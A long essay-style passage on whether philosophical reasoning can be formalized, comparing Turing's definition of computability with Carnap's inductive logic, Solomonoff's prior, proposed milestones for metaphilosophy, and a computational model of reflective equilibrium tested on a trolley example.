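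Philosophers still argue about what Turing made precise. De Benedetto (2021), in *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure*, argues that two recent sets of axioms for calculability describe different notions, one that goes back to Turing's clerk and one that goes back to Andrei Kolmogorov's idea of an algorithm. Rescorla, in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts that the definitions pick out the right functions but argues that using Turing's work to analyze the concept of computability is circular. A machine handles symbols, so we need a rule for which number each string of symbols stands for, and that rule must itself be computable. If Rescorla is right, mathematicians have used one of the most successful explications for decades without trouble even though it is circular, which should make people less worried about the circularity of metaphilosophy.

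The definition immediately made new proofs possible. One showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, *H*, existed. Someone could then write a program *D* that reads the text of any program, uses *H* to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, *D* would stop if and only if it didn't, so *H* cannot exist. Church and Turing used related arguments to show that Hilbert's problem has no solution. Gödel had proved in 1931 that one particular system of mathematics, if consistent, leaves some arithmetical questions undecided. Turing's definition allowed him to extend this result to every consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic.

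### Carnap and the grue emeralds

Carnap tried to make induction exact, as logicians had done for proof. In his 1950 book on probability, he looked for a purely logical measure of how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis. In a simple case with one property, if *s* of the *n* objects seen so far have the property, the measure he favored gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one has it. For example, if ten emeralds have been seen and all were green, the probability that the next one is green is 11/12.

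Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that such a rule depends on the choice of words. He used the word "grue", which can be defined as green until the end of 2040 and blue from then on. Ten green emeralds observed today fit "grue" as well as they fit "green". The rule therefore gives the first emerald examined in 2041 an 11/12 probability of being green and an 11/12 probability of being grue, which by then means blue. The emerald can't be both, yet the two probabilities add up to more than 1.

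Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words a language starts with, so we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial because its definition mentions one. If a language starts with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" describes things that are blue until the end of 2040 and green afterward, then "green" has to be defined as grue until the end of 2040 and bleen afterward. Carnap wanted to admit only simple qualitative properties. That is sensible, but deciding which properties are simple takes the kind of judgment that his logic was supposed to replace. His later work dealt with ever larger classes of measures instead of a single one.

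Hilary Putnam found a different problem in 1963. No prediction method that a computer can carry out can learn every pattern that a computer can generate. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. For any such method, a program can generate a sequence of 0s and 1s by working out what the method expects at each point, then writing a symbol to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence has a definite pattern because a program generates it, yet the method never predicts it better than a coin toss would.

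Some of Carnap's work survived, including exact definitions that improved a small part of philosophy. Carl Hempel had shown that plausible assumptions about confirmation imply that everything confirms everything. For instance, learning that the tide is high makes it more probable that the tide is high *and* tigers have stripes, so it seems to confirm the combined claim. Whatever confirms a claim should also confirm what follows from it, so the high tide confirms that tigers have stripes. Carnap distinguished evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from evidence that makes the probability high. The high tide confirms the combined claim in the first sense, but the principle that it must also confirm what follows from that claim holds only for the second.

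### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal relies on Turing's definition. He considers every program that a universal machine, one that can imitate any other, could run. The probability that he gives to a sequence *x* before seeing any data is

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum runs over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. (It leaves out programs that only add unnecessary bits to a shorter one.) The probability that the next symbol is 1 is then *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*).

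Suppose only three programs matter. One prints 1 forever and is 4 bits long, so its weight is 1/16. Another alternates between 1 and 0 and is 6 bits long, so its weight is 1/64. The third prints four 1s and then 0 forever and is 9 bits long, so its weight is 1/512. If the data begin with 1, 1, the alternating program no longer fits. After four 1s the other two still fit, but their weights are 32 to 1, so the next symbol is 1 with probability 32/33, or about 97%. The real sum has infinitely many terms but works the same way.

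Solomonoff's prior gives an exact version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Marcus Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes a case that this prior handles and some older methods do not. If a statistician starts by treating every possible proportion of black ravens as equally likely, the hypothesis that all ravens are black has probability zero, even after a million black ravens have been seen. Under Solomonoff's prior, a simple general law has a short program, so its probability starts above zero and can rise with evidence. Rathmanner and Hutter use cases like this in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) to argue that the theory has solid philosophical foundations.

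There is also a limit on how much worse a mixture of predictors can do than any predictor in it, and Sterkenburg proves it in one line. A predictor's loss is −log₂ *q* bits when it gave probability *q* to what then happened, so a prediction of 1/2 adds one bit and a prediction of 1/4 adds two. Each predictor in the mixture has a starting weight. If one has weight *w*, the mixture gives any sequence at least *w* times the probability that this predictor gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss is at most −log₂ *w* bits more than the predictor's. With a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits, however long the sequence.

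But Putnam's argument implies that a mixture that competes with every computable predictor can't itself be computable. Turing's definition faced a similar problem. If a program could list all the programs that always give an answer, one could compute a function missing from the list by adding 1 to the *n*th program's output for *n*. Turing's definition avoids this problem because it also admits programs that run forever, and no program can filter those out. Solomonoff's approach also admits such programs, but Sterkenburg concludes that this doesn't work for prediction because the result is still not a method that anyone could carry out.

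The choice of machine matters too. On another universal machine, printing 1 forever might take 10 bits, and printing four 1s and then 0s only 3. After four 1s, the weights would then favor a 0 by 128 to 1. This is Goodman's problem again, with the choice of programming language replacing the choice of vocabulary. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that theorists usually treat the choice as minor because the probabilities from any two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor, which enough data can outweigh. This is less helpful to people who have to act on little data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result by Jan Leike and Hutter that any way of acting, in any environment, counts as optimal for some choice of machine. Computable approximations may not agree even in the long run, because each has patterns it can't learn, and two of them may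 disagree forever.

### Dai's objection

Dai thinks the problem is more fundamental than the choice of machine. In *is induction unformalizable?* (2005) he imagines aliens selling sealed boxes that they say can tell whether any given program will stop. Scientists test a free sample every way they can and find no mistakes. But an AI that runs on Solomonoff's prior forbids the sale, because it gives zero probability to the existence of such a box and so must attribute all the correct answers to luck. People would be skeptical at first, but enough evidence would convince them.

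Letting the hypotheses include machines with such a box inside leaves the same problem, because the new prior gives zero probability to a stronger box that could predict those machines. Dai also tried weighting things by the length of their shortest description in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. That prior rules out a device that could determine the truth of every statement of set theory, because such a device has no finite description in set theory.

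Dai's 2012 post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* generalizes the point in the section "Apparent Unformalizability of 'Actual' Induction". For any probability distribution *P*, "the first object to which *P* gives less than some absurdly small probability" is a short description of an object. Dai thinks a correct formal version of Occam's razor should give anything with a short description a higher probability than that, but *P* does not. Since this holds for every *P*, no distribution can be the correct one.

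A commenter asked why a description should count if nobody can use it to compute the object. Dai replied that we can't be sure physics rules out a device that finds the object and gives it to us. Another commenter thought that if such a device existed, people should widen the meaning of "computable" to include whatever it does. That would be sensible, but they would be revising their formal theory for reasons the theory didn't contain, which is close to Dai's point.

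The best reply came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the thread under Dai's *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009). He wrote that Solomonoff's prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of reasoning about the universe, including reasoning about things that are not computable, and doesn't require the universe itself to be computable. If the scientists' thinking is computable, the prior will soon predict the box's answers about as well as they do. I think this defends the prior as a method of prediction but not as an account of belief, because the scientists can come to believe that the box works, while the prior still gives that zero probability. Dai limits his claim to the kinds of formalization that his arguments cover, and leaves open whether Solomonoff induction is good enough in practice.

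### Clear cases in philosophy

An explication seems to succeed to the extent that people already agreed about the cases it covers. Before 1936, people agreed that long multiplication is an effective method and that inspired guessing is not. They had no such agreement about alien boxes before Solomonoff, and his theory is still disputed there, though hardly anyone disputes what to expect after a long run of 1s.

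Nearly all philosophers accept that the stopped clock refutes the simple definition of knowledge, and that an argument fails if it relies on using a word in two senses, as the argument about the tide does. They agree much less about which final conclusion to draw, as Newcomb's problem shows. So there are plenty of clear cases for testing a theory of how objections defeat arguments, but few for testing a theory of how to reach the right philosophical view. Turing likewise took on only part of a larger subject, explaining calculation, which by definition needs no insight, but not the discovery of proofs.

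A commenter under *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argues that nobody can formalize philosophy before understanding thinking, which requires progress on consciousness. Turing formalized one kind of thinking without either, because a clerk can put everything that matters into a note. It's not clear that a philosopher can do the same with the hidden state in Dai's three-part model. Ben, for instance, might not be able to write down what the stopped clock had changed in him. One could test this by having philosophers stop halfway through a problem, leave the fullest notes they can, and hand over to someone else. If their successors did as well as people who had worked without interruption, the hidden state would be less of an obstacle than it seems.

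Some signs of success were visible before Turing's paper. Hilbert's problem had given people a definite use for a definition of computability, and partial definitions already covered many functions. Solomonoff could borrow an exact notion of a program. Carnap's project had a warning sign, since someone had to choose the right properties before the logic could be applied. No one in 1930 could have used these signs to predict which project would succeed, and people remember the vague ideas that became exact better than the ones that never did.

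Philosophy does not have two independently built formal models whose agreement would be convincing, as the agreement between Church's and Turing's models was. But it may have a question like Hilbert's. Leahy suspects that there is no correct way to do philosophy. Because this is a claim about every possible method, proving it would first require an exact definition of a philosophical method.

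## Which milestones would answer the charge?

Turing's contemporaries could use Hilbert's problem to tell that he had succeeded, but people who work on metaphilosophy have no comparable test. A commenter under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* did not know how anyone could tell that they had solved metaphilosophy, and another, under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, asked Dai what a solution would look like.

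Nobody seems to have published a list of tests for a theory of philosophical reasoning. Thane Ruthenis comes closest, in an essay on the website of AI Impacts, a research group. He wants definitions exact enough to show whether a piece of philosophical reasoning succeeded or failed, and thinks the lack of them is the main obstacle to expanding and automating the work. He doesn't divide the task into stages, but a commenter on Dai's 2019 post imagines three. Philosophers first make large progress on many problems, then notice a few "generators", or ways of producing solutions that work across subjects, and finally find reasons to trust these generators on new problems. The commenter didn't say how to tell when a stage was complete.

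The six milestones below combine these ideas with others from Dai, Leahy, Kosoy, the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. None of these people proposed the whole list or set these pass conditions.

| Milestone | Pass condition | Sign of failure | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Two competent readers, working alone, sort at least nine of ten new questions alike, with at least two on each side | Readers agree only when the author rules on the hard cases | Metaphilosophy is too broad |
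| Measure | Judges with different training give the same arguments similar scores, although nobody knows the right conclusion | Scores follow the judges' own conclusions | Philosophers get no feedback |
| Working model | A program that follows one recognized method produces a result its authors didn't put in | Every interesting output traces back to something its authors wrote in by hand | Years of work have given others nothing to build on |
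| Guarantee | A theorem states when a procedure for such questions settles on an answer, or how badly it can err | The proof assumes what it was meant to show, such as that the judges are reliable | The project is circular, or there is no right way to do philosophy |
| Prediction | A forecast made in advance comes true, and rival accounts did not make it | The theory explains each result only afterward | Philosophy is a leftover category |
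| Use | People or machines that apply the theory do better than a comparison group, on a measure its authors didn't design | The gain disappears when the comparison group gets equal time and practice | Other work matters more |

The threshold of nine questions is somewhat arbitrary, but two readers who sorted the questions by coin toss would agree on nine or more only about 1% of the time.

Failing to reach a milestone would also be informative. Dai wrote in 2019 that someone should attack the problem if only to produce evidence that it is hard, because he didn't know how else to persuade people to accept measures such as halting technological progress. He didn't expect even that evidence to be very persuasive. Failed attempts at milestones that people had agreed on in advance would probably persuade more people than his report that he wasn't getting far.

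### The later milestones in more detail

A measure is possible only if people can grade an argument without settling its conclusion. Someone who favors taking one box in Newcomb's problem, for example, can admit that one argument for taking both is better than another. Researchers already collect such grades for conceptual questions, which have no accessible right answer or agreed method but on which arguments can still make progress. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of how well AI models handle such questions. One of the tests includes 2,140 expert ratings, according to the research group Epoch AI.

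For a working model, the commenter who wrote about generators suggested translating a philosophical problem into one of a few standard forms and then solving that. A program that did this would pass if it solved a problem its developers hadn't used to build it. Kosoy wants to model an agent that invents a theory of agents to improve its own thinking. The model would pass only if the theory wasn't already written into the agent.

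A guarantee matters because philosophical debates may have no natural end. Dai thinks perhaps no fixed number of objections and replies would settle every philosophical question. A theorem could state the conditions under which a debate settles anyway. Kosoy hopes for theorems about which kinds of agents a learning system becomes. Negative results would also count as progress. If someone proved that a popular method can go back and forth forever on some class of questions, people would know not to rely on it for those questions.

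Dai argues partly from history that a theory should be useful. People once used philosophy to answer scientific questions one at a time, and later used it to work out a method for science, which answered them much faster. They did something similar with logic and decision theory. If metaphilosophy is the next example, it should speed up work on particular philosophical questions.

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a plan of Shulman's that would test this indirectly. Developers would train several very capable AIs, each with its own rules about things like how much weight to give intuitions or simplicity. They would see which AI did best on questions that people can check, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust its answers to questions that nobody can check. The blogger likes the plan but thinks it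 may fail, because good reasoning about checkable questions may consist mostly of fitting simple theories to data, whereas moral questions may also require the right starting intuitions. An AI with the wrong intuitions could then do best on all the checkable questions and still be wrong about ethics.

### New facts and old ones

Some of these milestones would be much better evidence than others. *Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos, 1970) gives a way to rank them. Scientists usually patch a theory when an observation contradicts it, so Lakatos judged the whole series of patched versions rather than any single version. A series is progressive if each new version keeps the successes of the last and makes unexpected predictions, some of which turn out to be correct. Otherwise it is degenerating, even if every version fits all the known facts.

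The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes several of Lakatos's examples. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to calculate when and where a comet would return, and decades later it did. Einstein's theory predicted that two stars would appear a different distance apart during a solar eclipse than at night, which nobody had thought to check. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society. When it happened in Russia instead, they found an explanation afterward, which Lakatos took as a sign that their program was lagging behind the facts.

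A theory gets no credit for a prediction that people would already expect from rival theories or common knowledge. Someone who has seen one white swan and concludes that all swans are white will correctly predict that the next one will be white, but Lakatos did not count this as progress.

His test also applies to smaller pieces of philosophy. Anna's repair to her definition of knowledge would have looked progressive if the clause she added had also given the right answer about the barn, which she wasn't thinking of at the time. It didn't, so she may need another clause.

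By this standard, specification is the weakest evidence of progress, because a careful writer can achieve it without discovering anything. A measure is harder to build but doesn't explain what it measures. Working models and guarantees can surprise the people who build them, though what is true of a program or an idealized procedure may not be true of people. A successful prediction establishes a new fact about philosophy itself. Use is the strongest evidence because it includes a prediction that people who apply the theory will do better than people who don't. It also gives them what they wanted a theory for. Specification and measure still have to come early, since nobody can test a prediction about good philosophy without a way to tell which philosophy is good.

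Lakatos was writing about empirical science, but Dai wants a normative theory, which makes predictions only when combined with a further assumption. For example, if critics tend to find real flaws eventually, then arguments the theory rates as flawed should lose more of their defenders over the next ten years than arguments it rates as sound.

Lakatos also accepted that a degenerating program can recover, so even a long run of failures wouldn't prove that a theory of philosophical reasoning is impossible.

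### False signs of progress

Lakatos warned against resolving a contradiction by mere "linguistic" reinterpretation. Restating an old puzzle in new words can easily look like progress. He gave a mathematical example elsewhere. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Mathematicians conjectured that this calculation gives 2 for every solid with flat faces. But a picture frame with mitered corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. A defender of the conjecture can say that a picture frame isn't the right type of solid, and say the same about each new counterexample, until the conjecture covers only the solids for which it is true.

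Translating philosophical words into technical ones carries the same risk. Kosoy suggests that "parsimony" refers to a simplicity prior, like Solomonoff's, and "intuition" to opaque reasoning inside an agent. These translations would be progress if they led to something the old words didn't.

One translation in the 2019 discussion does have implications that can be checked against examples, which a mere relabeling would not. A commenter proposed that people feel confused when new evidence makes their beliefs less certain, as when a coin that has landed heads 1,000 times in a row lands tails. This implies that surprise alone isn't confusing, which seems right. Any particular winning lottery number is extremely improbable, yet seeing it drawn makes nobody less sure how lotteries work. But people also find Newcomb's problem confusing, and reading about it doesn't give them new evidence in the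 ordinary sense, which is a problem for the proposal.

Capability without theory is harder to dismiss, because it may be what people need in practice. Bentham's Bulldog rates the philosophical answers of current AI models above those of most undergraduates but below those of PhD students, and expects later models to surpass the best human philosophers. Carlsmith also expects the capability to arrive by default. But evolution produced creatures that can do some philosophy, and nobody regards their existence as an explanation of how they do it. Shulman's plan could likewise produce a good philosopher without an explanation, if nobody could identify why the winning AI succeeded. It would produce something like a theory if the AI's rules were short and people could see why they worked.

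Agreement can mislead as well. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they make their mistakes independently, a unanimous verdict is right about 93% of the time. If they all learned from the same teacher and always give the same answer, a unanimous verdict is right only 70% of the time. Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for convergence among AI models, reasoning that models that were finding the truth should converge. They probably should, but models that make the same mistakes would also converge.

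Philosophers share training too. One commenter on Dai's 2019 post says that philosophers thought for 2,300 years that they had solved the problem of knowledge by defining knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. The real history was probably less tidy, but an entire profession can miss an objection that a student now grasps in a minute. This is why the measure milestone requires judges with different training.

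### Testing the specifications

Readers can already try the specification test on Dai's definition of philosophy, which is based on the lack of an established method, and on Kosoy's, which is based on the lack of agreed criteria of success. In the table, "yes" means that the definition counts the question as philosophical, and "unclear" means that careful readers could defend either answer. Nobody seems to have run the test with real readers, so the entries are estimates.

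| Question | No established method | No agreed criteria of success |
|---|---|---|
| Is 2,027 a prime number? | No | No |
| Does coffee raise blood pressure? | No | No |
| Is Fermat's Last Theorem true? (asked in 1900) | Unclear | No |
| Does a true belief that is right by luck count as knowledge? | Unclear | Yes |
| Should a player in Newcomb's problem take one box? | Yes | Yes |
| Do bees feel pain? | Unclear | Yes |
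| Which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right? | Yes | Yes |
| Why did the western Roman Empire fall? | No | Unclear |
| Is *Middlemarch* a better novel than *Emma*? | Unclear | Yes |
| Should Anna take a job in Oslo? | Unclear | Unclear |

In 1900 nobody knew how to find out whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true. Readers could therefore disagree about whether mathematicians had no method for it or had one, namely proof. Kosoy's definition avoids this disagreement because everyone knew what would count as a proof.

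Philosophers usually approach the question about luck by proposing a definition and looking for counterexamples. Whether this is an "established" method depends on whether the word means widely used or known to work. If it means known to work, then once a theory of philosophical reasoning gave people such a method, the questions it answered would no longer be philosophical, and the theory would no longer be about philosophy. Adding a date solves this, because the theory would then cover the questions that had no such method in, say, 2026.

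Kosoy's definition does better than Dai's, leaving two cases unclear instead of five. If two readers chose at random whenever a case was unclear, they would agree on at least nine cases about 75% of the time with her definition and 19% of the time with his. But her definition counts the comparison of two novels as philosophical, which few people would accept. It also depends on how readers divide life into domains, since Anna's decision might belong to career advice or to the question of how to live.

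Both definitions pick out questions, but a theory of philosophical reasoning must also specify what it explains about the reasoning. Dai's three-part model does that, but it doesn't rule anything out. A cook who tries a new sauce, tastes it and decides to be more careful with vinegar has also proposed, evaluated and updated. Even if two readers agreed that the model fits the reasoning behind all ten questions, their agreement wouldn't support the model, because it would fit any reasoning.

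The model might be more useful for labeling the steps in a philosophical conversation, but readers would disagree there too. Ben's stopped clock is both a new idea and a verdict on Anna's definition, so one reader might label it a proposal and another an evaluation. Allowing both labels would fix that. Updating is a more serious problem because readers can't see it happen.

Ruthenis has a more exact alternative. He thinks that the core of philosophical reasoning is finding concepts that let people study the parts of a domain separately. Imagine several thermometers in one room. Their readings rise and fall together, but once you know the room's temperature, one reading tells you almost nothing more about another. If *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are the readings and *H* is the temperature, then approximately

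*P*(*Lᵢ* | *H*, all the other readings) = *P*(*Lᵢ* | *H*).

Ruthenis takes this condition from John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. On this view, predicting a reading from a known temperature is ordinary reasoning, while coming up with the concept of temperature is philosophical. The view also implies that when experts keep disagreeing about which concepts to use, as they do in psychology, none of the proposed concepts is likely to be right.

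This is the most exact specification proposed so far, but probably the hardest to apply. Readers first have to decide what corresponds to the thermometer readings, and Ruthenis admits that how to choose them is an open question. For knowledge, the readings might be individual cases of people believing things, but for Newcomb's problem it is much less clear what they would be. Two readers could easily choose differently and then disagree about whether answering the question requires a new concept.

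So no specification of philosophy as a whole clearly passes. The best available is probably a combination that requires the theory to explain how people propose and evaluate arguments on questions without agreed criteria of success. This combination leaves out updating, which Dai considers essential.

Conceptual analysis is a narrower and better target. A commenter in the 2023 discussion describes it as looking for a definition and testing it against imagined cases. If you would still call a dark gray bird a raven, for example, then being black isn't part of what "raven" means. Readers would easily agree that the question about luck calls for this method and that the ones about coffee and Rome don't. The commenter admits that it is less clear how the method applies to a question such as why anything exists. But a programmer needs only one method to start building a working model, and this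 one is already specific enough.

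## Has any philosophical method been turned into a working program?

Programmers have turned at least three philosophical methods into working programs. In one program, a simulated thinker adjusts judgments and principles until they fit each other. In another, language models define a concept, look for counterexamples to the definition and repair it, as Anna and Ben did with knowledge. Other programs check proofs in metaphysics. Earlier programs include the philosopher John Pollock's OSCAR, which could withdraw a conclusion when it met a good enough reason against it.

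To meet the working-model milestone, a program must produce a result that its programmers did not put in. A program should pass if its programmers learn something about philosophy from results they couldn't predict without running it, as chess programmers sometimes learn about chess from their programs' moves. The requirement can't be taken literally, because everything a program prints follows from its code and its input, so no program could pass.

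### Reflective equilibrium as a search

Researchers who apply for grants usually have to name their method, and philosophers often put down reflective equilibrium, according to Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*. Critics have long complained that descriptions of it are too vague to be of use, and Timothy Williamson doubted that they share a core idea that anyone could spell out consistently. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered by writing the method as a program. It has four parts:

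- **Sentences.** Someone lists the sentences that matter to a topic. The list also includes the negation of each.
- **Arguments.** Someone also lists the valid arguments that connect these sentences, so the program can work out what follows from what.
- **Commitments.** These are the sentences that the thinker accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may conflict in less obvious ways, and the thinker can stay neutral on some sentences.
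- **Theory.** This is a consistent set of sentences, called principles. Its content is everything that follows from them by the listed arguments.

The program gives every combination of commitments *C* and theory *T* a score, which depends partly on the commitments *C*₀ that the thinker started with:

*Z*(*C*, *T* | *C*₀) = *α*_A · *A*(*C*, *T*) + *α*_S · *S*(*T*) + *α*_F · *F*(*C* | *C*₀)

*A* (account) measures how closely the theory's content matches the commitments. *S* (systematicity) is high when few principles have many consequences. *F* (faithfulness) measures how much of the starting point survives. The three weights add up to 1 and determine how much each matters.

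Each of the three measures equals 1 − *x*², where *x* is a shortfall. Let *N* be the number of sentences, not counting negations.

- For account, *x* is a number of penalty points divided by *N*. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point, and each consequence of the theory that the thinker hasn't accepted costs 0.3.
- For systematicity, *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content.
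- For faithfulness, *x* is again a number of points divided by *N*. Each starting commitment that the thinker has dropped or now denies costs 1 point. New commitments cost nothing.

The program first holds the commitments fixed and looks for the theory with the highest score. Then it holds that theory fixed and looks for the commitments with the highest score. It alternates between these two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues proved that the program always stops, because there are finitely many combinations and it moves only when the score improves.

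The program can still stop short of the best combination, because it never changes the theory and the commitments at the same time. It may reach a point where changing either one alone would not improve the score, but changing both together would. Beisbart and colleagues therefore distinguish the point where the process stops from a global optimum, which is a combination with the best possible score. They call a global optimum a full equilibrium if its theory implies all the commitments and nothing else.

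### A trolley example

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the program with four sentences about sacrificing one person to save five:

- *Judge*: A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- *Switch*: A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- *Bridge*: A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five workmen.
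- *Principle*: A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

*Principle* implies *Judge* and *Bridge* but contradicts *Switch*. The thinker initially accepts *Judge*, *Switch* and *Bridge*. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

Suppose the program tries *Principle* as the whole theory. *Principle* contradicts one commitment, which adds a penalty of 1 point. It also implies itself, which the thinker hasn't accepted yet, and this adds 0.3. The shortfall is 1.3/4 = 0.325, so account is 1 − 0.325², or about 0.894. The table compares this theory with one that only repeats the thinker's three judgments, then gives the score after the thinker revises the commitments.

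| Theory | Commitments | *A* | *S* | *F* | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Judge*, *Switch*, *Bridge* | The original three | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.909 |
| *Principle* | The original three | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| *Principle* | *Judge*, not *Switch*, *Bridge*, *Principle* | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

A theory that only repeats the judgments fits them almost perfectly but systematizes little, so the program adopts *Principle*. It then has the thinker accept *Principle* and deny *Switch*. No further change raises the score, and the thinker has reached a full equilibrium.

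The result depends on the weights. Freivogel also ran simulations with weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, which count the starting point much more and systematicity much less. With these weights, the theory that repeats the three judgments scores 0.972 and *Principle* scores 0.951. The thinker keeps *Switch*, concludes that *Principle* is false, and ends with a score of 0.975. So two people could run the same program on the same judgments and disagree about the trolley, and they couldn't use the program to decide whose weights are better. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the right weights belong to the method itself, vary with the topic, or are up to each thinker.

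They regard this as useful because it shows that some old disputes were premature. For example, critics say that reflective equilibrium is too conservative and its defenders deny it, but each side can be right for some choice of weights.

### How often the program succeeds

Beisbart and colleagues first ran simulations with seven sentences. The process reached a global optimum from 95% of 500 random starting points. When they varied the weights instead, it reached one in 88% of 500 runs.

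The numbers fell when other researchers tried a wider range of cases. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) compared four versions of the program in 576,000 setups, with six to nine sentences, 200 randomly generated sets of arguments and 36 combinations of weights. For the original version, 76% of endpoints were global optima. The process could reach only about half of the global optima from the given starting point (chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* for both findings). Only about 9% of the endpoints were full equilibria (chapter *Full RE States*). Freivogel and Cacean concluded that the results depend too much on the details of each setup to support a general verdict on any version.

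One of these details is the square in 1 − *x*². Freivogel and Cacean point out in their *Introduction* that nothing motivates the square, so they also tried 1 − *x*. The share of full equilibria then rose to about 24%.

The square also affects behavior that looks like good reasoning. In one of the 2021 examples, the thinker starts with five commitments, and two rival principles each cover only some of them. The program adopts one of the rivals, adds a leftover commitment as a second principle, and brings the other commitments into line. Everything now fits, but the program then drops the second principle, and after that the commitment it covered. This resembles a philosopher who first patches a theory and later sees that it is better without the patch. It happens because squaring makes the penalty for a single misfit very small once everything else fits. With 1 − *x* and the same weights,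 the single principle scores better from the start, so there is no patch to remove.

For the versions without the square, Freivogel and Cacean noticed a sharp line in their charts and then proved why it was there, as they explain in their *Summary*. If account has more weight than faithfulness, the theory in every global optimum fits the commitments perfectly. If faithfulness has more weight, a thinker at a global optimum has never given up a starting commitment. So a tiny change in the weights can determine whether a thinker will give up starting commitments for the sake of a good theory.

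### Do different thinkers agree?

Critics of reflective equilibrium often say that people who start with different views will end with different views. Freivogel tested this with 13,000 random sets of arguments and two random starting points for each. In about half of the 26,000 cases, the simulated thinker could reach a full equilibrium. The program breaks ties at random, so a thinker can sometimes reach several equilibria from the same starting point, but in 77% of the cases with a full equilibrium it could reach only one. When two thinkers with different starting points could each reach exactly one full equilibrium, they reached the same one in only 27% of pairs.

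Freivogel also counted how often two thinkers could combine their views without contradiction. At the start 7% of pairs could, and at the end 31% could. He attributes the increase to systematicity, which rules out most theories. Agreement was indeed higher in his further simulations when systematicity had more weight. Both percentages cover only thinkers who reached a full equilibrium, and Freivogel had chosen the weights because they made full equilibria common. The method may therefore do worse in general.

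Of the pairs whose views were compatible at the start, 17% ended up contradicting each other. Freivogel explains that sometimes any theory covering both starting points was so unsystematic that each thinker preferred a neater one, and the two neater theories were incompatible. The method therefore created new disagreements between thinkers who followed it correctly, whereas philosophers usually worry that it preserves old ones.

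He then tested the more extreme charge that the method can justify anything. With seven sentences there are 2,186 possible starting points. In a typical case, about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but there were only about 22 different equilibria among these, so the method eliminates most positions. Yet in all 30 sets of arguments he tested this way, every sentence was accepted in some full equilibrium and denied in another. Freivogel doesn't find this troubling, because people who learned of such disagreement would have a reason to think again. That is reasonable, but his simulated thinkers never learn what the others think, so the program can't show whether thinking again would help.

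Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled whole communities in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. They found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though every member was sure to reach one. Brun and colleagues describe a later model by the same pair, in which members tell each other how they have classified particular cases and take those classifications into account. The more members communicated, the more likely they were to settle on the same principle. But some of this agreement comes from following precedent, so it is weaker evidence for the principle than agreement among people who worked alone.

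Brun and colleagues also describe a study by Richard Lohse of how citizens with different moral doctrines might come to share one conception of justice. John Rawls, who gave reflective equilibrium its name, suspected that such agreement would require most of the doctrines to imply that conception. Lohse found that agreement becomes more likely when more of them imply it. This result is a good check on the program but not much of a discovery, since Lohse had to write those implications into the list of arguments.

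### Who chooses the sentences?

The most serious objection to the program is that, in Dai's terms, it evaluates ideas but doesn't propose any. Someone has to list every sentence and argument before it starts, and none can be added while it runs. If the list included Anna's definition of knowledge but not the stopped clock, the program could never produce the clock example.

Adding a fifth sentence to the trolley example shows how much this matters. The sentence, *Redirect*, says that people may redirect a threat from five people to one but must not use anyone's death as a means of saving others. Suppose it implies *Judge*, *Switch* and *Bridge*. With the first set of weights, *Redirect* scores 0.992 as a theory and *Principle* scores 0.944. Once the thinker accepts *Redirect*, the score is 1, the highest possible, and *Switch* survives. The thinker was right to give up *Switch* only relative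 to a list that lacked a better principle.

The original four sentences come from a reconstruction of a 2008 article in which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the bystander may not divert the trolley. The program reached her conclusion partly because it was given her principle.

Beisbart and colleagues think people can overcome the program's main limitations by extending it or interpreting its parts differently. For instance, if critics worry about odd predicates like "grue", whoever makes the list can leave them out. But Carnap's logic of induction had the same weakness. A better reply is that the program represents how to justify a view in light of the arguments people already have, and that when someone thinks of a new sentence, users can add it and run the program again. This is fair, but the program then covers only part of the method, because a philosopher trying to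 reach reflective equilibrium also looks for new principles and cases.

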